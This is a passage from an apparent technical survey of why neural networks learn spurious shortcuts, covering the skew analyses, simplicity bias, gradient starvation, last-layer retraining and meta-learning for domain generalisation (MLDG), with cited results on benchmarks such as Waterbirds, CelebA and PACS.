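Real images are more varied than the four points. With more training images, a classifier needs larger weights to give all of them a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They haven't proved that it must happen, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult examples.

Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features that give every example a margin of 1, and let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest that do so for the bias-conflicting examples alone. Because there are few bias-conflicting examples, $\|w_{\min}\|$, the length of that vector, is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, and this gap is called the *geometric skew*.

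Take $B = 1$. A classifier that ignores the background needs weights of length $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Setting $w_{\text{sp}} = 1$ instead gives every bias-aligned example its full margin from the background alone. It also moves each bias-conflicting example by 1 in the wrong direction, so the invariant features have to supply a margin of 2 there, which $2w_{\min}$ does. The total length is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\min}\|^2}$. If $\|w_{\text{all}}\| = 10$ and $\|w_{\min}\| = 2$, that comes to 4.1 instead of 10, so the maximum-margin classifier cannot be the one that ignores the background. (The argument needs $w_{\min}$ to put the bias-aligned examples on the correct side as well, but in the measurements this requirement added little to its length.)

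Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into bounds on the spurious weight. Leaving out some small correction terms, they are

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

The upper bound holds because the invariant weights must give the bias-conflicting examples a margin of $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$. This requires the invariant weights to have a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\min}\|$, and the norm of the full weight vector cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$.

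When the ratio $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background of a bias-aligned example then lowers its margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 falls to −0.6 or below and is misclassified. When the ratio is 0.9, the spurious weight is at most 0.11. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at most 0.22, and the same example is still classified correctly. The ratio falls as bias-conflicting examples become rarer, which is why accuracy in the digit experiment fell as the correlation rose.

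The theorem covers linear classifiers only. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example with real measurements from a dataset on obesity. They picked training examples so that use of public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. A maximum-margin linear classifier trained on these examples was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed and 57.2% accurate where they disagreed. When trained on the original data, in which transport use and obesity were only weakly related, it made no test errors.

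The argument applies to deep networks only by analogy, but it can explain some strange failures. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted nearly all of 18,000 training pictures of cats and dogs blue and about 20 of them green. On green test pictures, the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard deep network for images, fell by 20% or more, although the tint had no connection with the label. They suggest that the spurious feature was the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference is a copy of the picture when the tint is blue and a negative of it when the tint is green. Weights that recognise a cat in the copy therefore work on almost all of the training data but fail on green pictures.

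### Statistical skew

Gradient descent always stops after a finite time, which leaves the model with some reliance on the background even on the four points, where there is no geometric skew.

At the start all the weights are zero, and every example has the same influence on the gradient. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average of $y\,x$ over the training data. For the spurious feature, that average is

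$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the average for the spurious feature is $0.8B$, while the average for the invariant feature is 1. If $B = 1$, the classifier begins by giving the background 80% as much weight as the animal. With $p = 0.5$, the spurious average is zero and the problem does not arise.

Later steps reduce this share very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the case $B = 1$ exactly for the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. After training for time $t$ (roughly, the number of steps multiplied by their size), the weights are

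$$w_{\text{inv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

For $p = 0.9$, the ratio $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ starts at 0.80, falls to 0.46 at $t = 10$ and 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$, and is still 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

The spurious weight never shrinks. It levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10 for $p = 0.9$, where the more numerous bias-aligned examples fit so much better than the exceptions that the two groups' gradients on this weight cancel. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight $w_{\text{inv}}$ falls only because $w_{\text{inv}}$ keeps growing. Under this loss, an example's gradient is proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the weights move less as the examples fit better, and $w_{\text{inv}}$ grows only like $\ln t$. The ratio therefore decays like $1/\ln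 t$, and halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

This leftover weight causes no errors on the four points, since $w_{\text{inv}}$ is always larger. It can cause errors if the test data contain a stronger background or a less distinct animal than the training data. At a ratio of 0.17, a misleading background six times as strong as any in training would change the prediction. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a similar $1/\ln t$ rate, with a factor that grows with $p$, for linear classifiers on every easy-to-learn task without geometric skew.

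To look for the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. For a balanced control set, they included each of 30,000 digit images twice, once with a background that agreed with the label and once with one that did not. For the skewed set, they duplicated the images whose background agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Copies add no new points, so a maximum-margin classifier would be the same for both sets. But the network trained on the skewed set was less robust when the background changed at test time. A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line as the spurious feature. Even the ResNet trained on balanced images was not fully robust, and they suspect there are further causes specific to neural networks.

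The two skews also need different remedies. Training on the bias-conflicting examples more often removes the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because it doesn't change which points the classifier has to fit.

### Simplicity bias

Neither skew requires the spurious feature to be simpler than the invariant one, but it often is, and that creates a separate problem. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. For example, a nearly linear boundary on colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears, while a boundary based on shape would be more accurate but far more complicated.

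Shah and colleagues built synthetic data from simple and complex features. A simple feature has one class on the left and the other on the right. In a complex feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four cuts. They trained several kinds of network on data with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they then randomised some of them. Randomising all 49 complex features had no effect on the networks' accuracy, while randomising the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, which shows that the complex features were not too hard to learn.

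The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues constructed data in which the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features, now with seven bands each, predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on fresh data from the same distribution. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix this. So simplicity bias can raise the error even without distribution shift.

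They also tested images made of two halves, with a handwritten 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. The data have $d$ coordinates, of which one is simple, one has three bands and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the banded one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. This is partly because one class lies in the middle of the banded coordinate and the other on both sides, so the average of $y\,x$ (see the previous section) is zero and the early steps hardly change its weights.

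It is less clear how far this carries over to natural images, because it is hard to define a single feature of a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason. They give a rigorous definition and show that the bias occurs under it, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

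### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy helps explain why a network may not learn other features after the one that simplicity bias leads it to learn first. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An example on which the network is 99% sure of the right answer therefore has a fiftieth of the influence of one on which it is undecided. If the grass alone makes the network 99% sure that a picture shows a cow, the picture contributes almost nothing to learning the cow's shape.

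The name *gradient starvation* comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where features that appear often in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

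$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger would leave the network responding less to $j$. The accompanying theorem shows that this happens when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in some of the same examples. The proof assumes a "linearised" network, one so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights throughout training.

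If lost gradient is the cause, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help. *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}\|^2$, where $\hat{y}$ contains the network's scores before they become probabilities. In the linearised theory, this removes the coupling between features.

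On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% average accuracy but 40.4% on the worst group, blond men. A variant of spectral decoupling, with four settings to tune, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. On the pooled data of Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, about as high as with IRM, without using the division into two domains. However, the researchers tuned the settings on the test domain, which a trainer could not do in practice.

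The network trained with spectral decoupling still followed colour on blank coloured images. The penalty had therefore left the shortcut in place while allowing the network to learn shape as well and give it more weight. The theory predicts this, though a penalty on confidence could also help in other ways.

### Memorisation and label noise

Many networks are *overparameterised*, meaning that they have more weights than training examples and can fit almost any set of labels. Such a network can also use a shortcut for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. A model without the capacity to memorise would get those exceptions wrong during training, so ERM would favour the invariant features as long as they were right more often than the shortcut.

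Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse the choice for a linear classifier whose inputs include thousands of irrelevant random numbers, which it can use to memorise individual examples. The invariant features predict the true labels perfectly, and the spurious feature agrees with them in a share $\gamma$ of cases. Someone then flips a random share $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier can fit all $n$ examples in either of two ways:

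- It can use the invariant features and memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples.
- It can use the spurious feature and memorise every example on which that feature disagrees with the given label, a share of $\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$.

A model that relies on the shortcut must therefore memorise $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more examples than one that relies on the invariant features. With 1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no label noise, the first model memorises 10 examples and the second none. With a quarter of the labels flipped ($\eta = 0.25$), they memorise 255 and 250, so the difference falls from 10 examples to 5.

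Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so the outcome depends on what each option costs in total. Let $a$ be the length of the weights the first classifier puts on the invariant features, and $b$ the length of those the second puts on the spurious feature. Qiao and Low proved that the shortcut solution is, with high probability, at least as small overall if

$$a^2 - b^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

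where $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example. More label noise and a stronger spurious correlation both make this easier to satisfy. More data make it harder, since the number of exceptions grows with $n$. That is not at odds with the earlier point that more data need not help under distribution shift, because here the training data already contain some of the bias-conflicting examples.

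In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 3,000 irrelevant features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the classifier made almost no errors on bias-conflicting test examples when the labels were clean. Its error on them rose steadily as Qiao and Low added label noise. On Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive with IRM when there was almost no label noise, but fell behind as they increased it. IRM is less affected because its penalty reverses the gradient once the network becomes too confident, which makes memorising harder.

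IRM's resistance to noise gave it no clear advantage on photographs. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds into two domains with different shares of the rare combinations. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6%, and IRM's from 78.5% to 63.3%. They suggest IRM may have shown no clear advantage because networks already trained on other images need fewer steps and so memorise less, because the two domains were too similar for IRM, or because the spurious feature is not the easier one to learn. In CelebA, for instance, a person's gender could be harder to recognise than their hair colour.

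### A shortcut in the XOR problem

Most of the theorems so far concern linear or linearised models, in which the features are fixed and training only sets their weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that has to learn its features. The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step.

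Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so no linear rule on the two can work. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that training goes through distinct phases. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network's predictions soon match the shortcut on nearly all inputs.

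The rest of training, which is most of it, resembles gradient starvation. The network is now confident on the bias-aligned examples, so their gradients shrink and the shortcut grows more slowly. The gradient for the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as that confidence rises, so those weights barely grow. When there is no shortcut, a network of this kind can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than linearly in $d$, but training on the same number with the shortcut gives nearly 100% accuracy on bias-aligned examples and nearly 0% on bias-conflicting ones.

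The proof of suppression requires an extreme correlation, in which $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$ and so tends to zero as $d$ grows. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the outcome can be different. The network gets the exceptions badly wrong, so their gradients stay large and eventually stop the shortcut from growing, or even reverse it. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

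$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so with fewer exceptions the network takes several times as long to learn the real rule.

LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this case, but their simulations with $d = 100$ agree with the calculation. When exceptions were common enough, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the trained network contained two separate subnetworks, one for each feature. The next section gives evidence that large networks trained on real images also learn both the invariant and the spurious feature.

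## What ordinarily trained networks get wrong and what they learn anyway

The previous section explained why gradient descent comes to rely on shortcuts, but left open how much this reduces accuracy on realistic data and whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the invariant feature.

### How large the losses are

A standard network trained with ERM reached 98.1% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 74.9% on the worst group (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, ERM averaged 88.6% overall and 41.7% on the worst group (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*).

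New domains cause similar losses. For the tumour-detection data in WILDS, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on fresh tissue images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from elsewhere. Part of such a gap may come from the new images being harder rather than from the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. In their task of finding wheat heads in photographs, a model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on fields in other countries. When the training set included some images from those countries, the score on the same test fields was 63.3%, so the shift accounts for about 14 points.

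*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) compared how well intensive-care models predict on data from their training source and on data from elsewhere, using records of 334,812 stays from four sources in Europe and the United States. One task was to predict, hour by hour, whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within six hours. Models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on data from Amsterdam scored 0.885 there but 0.675 on eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals. A model trained on eICU itself scored 0.875 on eICU, so the American cases were hardly more difficult to predict.

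The same check can reveal a loss that would otherwise look like a gain. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.741 on eICU and 0.764 on MIMIC, a database from another American hospital, but a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.816 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that models may learn local routines. If a hospital orders a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect an infection, a model can predict sepsis from the fact that the tests were ordered instead of from the patient's condition, and those predictions fail where the routine is different.

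### Agents that call the wrong tool

Shortcuts also appear in reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives a reward for good results. Unlike in ERM, the model generates its own training data by acting, but training maximises average reward on the training tasks much as ERM minimises average loss. In both cases, a decision made for a bad reason counts as much as one made for a good reason if the result is the same.

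Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model with seven billion weights on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as a line resembling a web index entry. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, it searched the web for 0.9% of problems without the tag and 40.1% with it. When the model was trained without tags, the figures were 0.1% and 1.5%.

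Accuracy hardly changed in that experiment (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it), so checking only the final answers would have missed the problem. A different tag, which specified the format of the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The shortcut did not always form. When Yang and colleagues instead put Python-related tags on the mathematics problems, the model did not learn to run needless code on factual questions. They think this is because it had not learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The meaning of the tag also mattered, since Python-related tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

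The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When 80% of the examples with the formatting tag were factual questions, the tag raised needless searches on harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Each setting was a single run of 30 training steps on one fairly small model, so the threshold may be quite different elsewhere. The argument about competence also rests on only two tasks. Penalising every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary removed nearly all of the effect without lowering accuracy, but a trainer has to suspect this kind of shortcut before penalising it.

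### The invariant feature is often there

A network that fails when the background is misleading may never have learned to recognise the bird. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images on which bird and background agree | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
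|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognised the birds almost equally well in all three cases, even when the training data contained no bias-conflicting examples. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The errors therefore seem to come from giving the background too much weight.

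These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top and a harder object below. They then tested whether a new linear classifier could identify the lower object from the network's internal features. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the lower halves alone.

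With perfect agreement, the original network misclassified every image in its worst group. Its features still identified the lower object when that was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. The two sets of results are compatible because Shah and colleagues had tested only perfect agreement and only the network's own predictions.

### Retraining the last layer

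If the fault lies mainly in the weights on the features, it should be enough to change those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, though most later work calls it last-layer retraining. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, so that each input $x$ becomes a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$.
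3. Build a small balanced set, with every available example from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer $w$ to the $m$ examples in this set:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(w^\top \phi(x_i), y_i) + \mu \|w\|_1.$$

The penalty $\mu\|w\|_1$, which is $\mu$ times the sum of the absolute weights, sets the weights of many unneeded features to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different random samples and averaged the weights.

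A short calculation shows why balance matters. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and suppose the background agrees with the label in a share $p$ of cases. If the two classes are equally common, and bird and background are independent within each class, the best prediction adds

$$s \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the log-odds that the bird is a waterbird. In the Waterbirds training set $p$ is 0.95, so the background shifts the log-odds by 2.94. That is enough to overrule any bird that the network would otherwise identify with less than 95% confidence. In a balanced set $p$ is 0.5 and the term is zero.

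The table compares the results with those of the original ERM networks. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the shortcut is that negation words often appear in contradictions. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
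|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because it is weighted by the group sizes in the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Worst-group accuracy is close to that of group DRO, a method covered later that trains the whole network with a group label for every training example. Group DRO scored 3 points higher on MultiNLI and 1.5 points lower on Waterbirds.

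This requires balanced data, which normally means knowing the shortcut and labelling some examples by group. Retraining the last layer seemed to be an exception, because it can help even when the held-out data are an imbalanced part of the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that fresh data counteract neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features for each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. Their evidence instead pointed to better group balance in the held-out set as the main reason. They also found that two newer variants that seem not to need balanced data balance the groups implicitly.

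Without group labels, the gains from last-layer retraining vary much more between datasets. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained without these labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, but it rose by only 1.2 points on CivilComments and fell by 2.6 points on MultiNLI.

Their own method gives more weight to held-out examples on which the network assigns a low probability to the true label. It finds the few directions in feature space along which these weighted examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. It reached 71.6% on CivilComments and 69.7% on MultiNLI, against 63.2% and 66.4% for ERM. Inferring which examples the network neglects can also lower accuracy. On a registry of heart patients, an earlier method that reweights examples by their loss reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to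 52.7%.

Changing the last layer cannot recover information that its input features lack. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. Selecting features from all the layers and training a classifier on them significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

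When shape and texture in an image pointed to different objects, a standard network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### When ERM needs no help

Retraining the last layer on balanced data, where the shortcut no longer works, is still a form of ERM. Ordinary training data may sometimes weaken a shortcut in the same way if it comes from varied enough domains.

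Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM does better when the training domains differ more. On the usual version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 28.3% in the test domain. When they lowered colour's agreement with the label in the second training domain from 80% to 50%, the test score rose to 49.5%.

The result is useful, but the difference between the domains probably did not cause it. ERM pools the data, so only colour's overall agreement with the label matters here. That agreement fell from 85% to 70%, below the 75% for shape. Two identical domains with 70% agreement would give ERM the same pooled distribution and should produce much the same model.

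Zheng and Teng's regression example has the same problem. An unreliable input equals the target plus noise of variance $c$, and the target itself has noise of variance $b$. With pooled data, least squares gives the unreliable input a weight of $b/(b+\bar{c})$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$ over the domains. They compared three domains, where $c$ ranges from 1 to 3, with thirty domains, where it ranges from 1 to 30. With $b = 1$, the weight falls from 0.33 to 0.06, but it would also be 0.06 if $c$ were 15.5 in every domain.

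Their theorems do not establish the claim either. They assume that no two domains differ by more than a set limit, and the guarantee improves as that limit rises. But identical domains satisfy the assumption for any limit, so they would get the same guarantee as domains that differ by the full limit.

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network first learns the easiest features that explain all its training data. A shortcut that works in only one domain does not explain the data from the others, so a network trained on several domains should favour features common to all of them.

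To test this, they gave each handwritten digit its own shade of grey as a background in one domain and its own texture in another. Networks trained on either domain alone scored 16.4% and 14.8% on plain digits. A network trained on both scored 24%, which is still poor when guessing gives about 10%. On PACS, accuracy on the held-out style rose as they added training styles, even though the total number of images stayed the same.

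Variety can also reduce accuracy if it differs between classes. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a network on art paintings of the seven PACS classes, and it classified 61.7% of sketches correctly. When they replaced the paintings of giraffes with sketches of giraffes, the network labelled every sketch a giraffe and accuracy fell to 13%. This happened even though the training images had become more similar to the test images by a standard measure. The startup's blood test failed for the same reason, because its healthy and sick men came from different populations.

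The intensive-care data partly support pooling. When predicting sepsis at a Swiss hospital, a model trained on the other three sources scored 0.746, compared with 0.722 for the best model trained on only one of them and 0.785 for a model trained on the hospital's own data. Pooling did not help predict kidney injury at the same hospital, where the pooled model scored 0.683, the best single-source model 0.709 and the model trained on the hospital's own data 0.826. Rockenschaub and colleagues think training on more hospitals would help because at least one would then be more likely to resemble the new hospital. If so, the improvement would come more from coverage than from learning shared features.

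### What this means for remedies

If ERM has already learned good features, a remedy may only need to select among them. Last-layer retraining does this at the end of the network, and later sections discuss masks that select weights or neurons throughout it. Selection requires some evidence about which features are reliable, and it cannot help where the invariant features are missing, as the car and truck features largely were when the digit was perfectly correlated with the label. In such cases training has to change, and meta-learning and adversarial learning try to do this.

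## Meta-learning that simulates the shift during training

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it does well on new ones. The best-known algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) describes the inner and outer loops that MAML shares with several related algorithms. The inner loop takes trial gradient steps on a few examples of one task. The outer loop then changes the initial weights to lower the loss after such steps. To adapt the model to a new task, a trainer takes the same few steps on examples of that task.

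Domain generalisation rules out this last stage, because the trainer has no data from the new domain. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which keeps the two loops but takes the trial step on some of the training domains and checks whether it also reduces the loss on the others.

### How MLDG works

Each training iteration has four steps:

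1. Split the training domains at random into a meta-train group and a meta-test group. If the domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, the cartoons might form the meta-test group this time.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ on a batch from the meta-train group, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and take a trial step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)$.
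3. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ of the trial weights on a batch from the meta-test group.
4. Discard the trial weights and update the original ones by gradient descent on

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\beta$ is the weight of the meta-test loss. The next iteration draws a new split.

An approximation shows how this differs from ordinary training. When the weights move by a small amount, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with that movement. The trial step moves the weights by $-\alpha \nabla F$, so $G(\theta - \alpha \nabla F) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha \nabla F \cdot \nabla G$, and the objective becomes

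$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta) \cdot \nabla G(\theta).$$

The first two terms amount to ordinary training on all the domains, except for the weight given to each group. The third term lowers the objective when the two groups' gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that reduces the loss on one group also reduces it on the other.

Take a network with only two weights, and let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\nabla F = (1, 2)$ and $\nabla G = (1, 1)$, the dot product is 3, so the trial step lowers the meta-test loss by about 0.3. If instead $\nabla G = (1, -1)$, the two groups' gradients have opposite signs for the second weight. The dot product is then −1, and the same trial step raises the meta-test loss by about 0.1.

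The third term affects the update only through how the dot product changes with the weights, so it pushes the weights towards regions where the domains agree rather than simply blocking steps on which they conflict. If the gradients did not change with the weights, MLDG would take the same steps as ordinary training on $F + \beta G$. The term also fades once a network fits all its training domains, because both gradients are then close to zero. MLDG can therefore change the path of training, and so which of the many well-fitting models it reaches, but once training has reached one, the term barely pushes it towards another.

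### The cost of second derivatives

The update in step 4 needs the gradient of $G(\theta')$ with respect to the original weights, which is

$$(I - \alpha H_F)\, \nabla G(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. For a network with ten million weights, $H_F$ would have 100 trillion entries. Software can multiply it by a vector without ever building it, but has to backpropagate through the trial step as well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, timed 3,000 iterations on PACS with a small ResNet. Training on the pooled data took 11 minutes and MLDG took 50.

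First-order MLDG requires less computation. According to *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026), it treats the trial step as a constant when differentiating the meta-test loss, so $H_F$ drops out. The method still favours agreement between the gradients of $F$ and $G$. The gradient of $-\alpha \nabla F \cdot \nabla G$ is $-\alpha(H_G \nabla F + H_F \nabla G)$, and first-order MLDG keeps the $H_G \nabla F$ term because it still evaluates the meta-test gradient at the trial weights. Over many splits, the domains switch between the two groups, so both terms contribute equally. For small steps, first-order MLDG therefore keeps half of the effect on average.

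### The original experiments

Li and colleagues first tried MLDG on a synthetic problem with nine domains. The true boundary between the two classes was a diagonal line, but each domain bent it differently. A small network trained on eight pooled domains learned a boundary that curved in one corner, whereas MLDG's boundary was nearly straight.

The PACS experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on each style when that style was held out of training. The middle column is MLDG with $\alpha = 0$, which removes the trial step and leaves only $F + \beta G$.

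| Held-out style | Pooled training | MLDG without the trial step | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 64.9% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Cartoons | 64.3% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Photographs | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| Sketches | 53.1% | 55.3% | 59.0% |
| Average | 67.2% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

MLDG gained 2.8 points on average, and removing the trial step erased about 2.1 of them. Most of the gain came from sketches, the style on which pooled training did worst. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

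The same procedure works for reinforcement learning, with low reward taking the place of high loss. In Cart-Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. Li and colleagues created nine domains with different pole lengths, trained on six and tested on the other three. Pooled training scored 97 on average, less than the 134 from training on a single random domain, and MLDG scored 165. Pooled scores varied so much between the ten repetitions (±73) that their average is a poor guide to a typical run. When the cart's weight also varied, pooled training scored 144 and MLDG 171.

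In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the domains differed in the height of the mountains. MLDG and pooled training each failed in 5% of trials on new mountains. In successful trials, MLDG took 126 steps on average and pooled training took 141.

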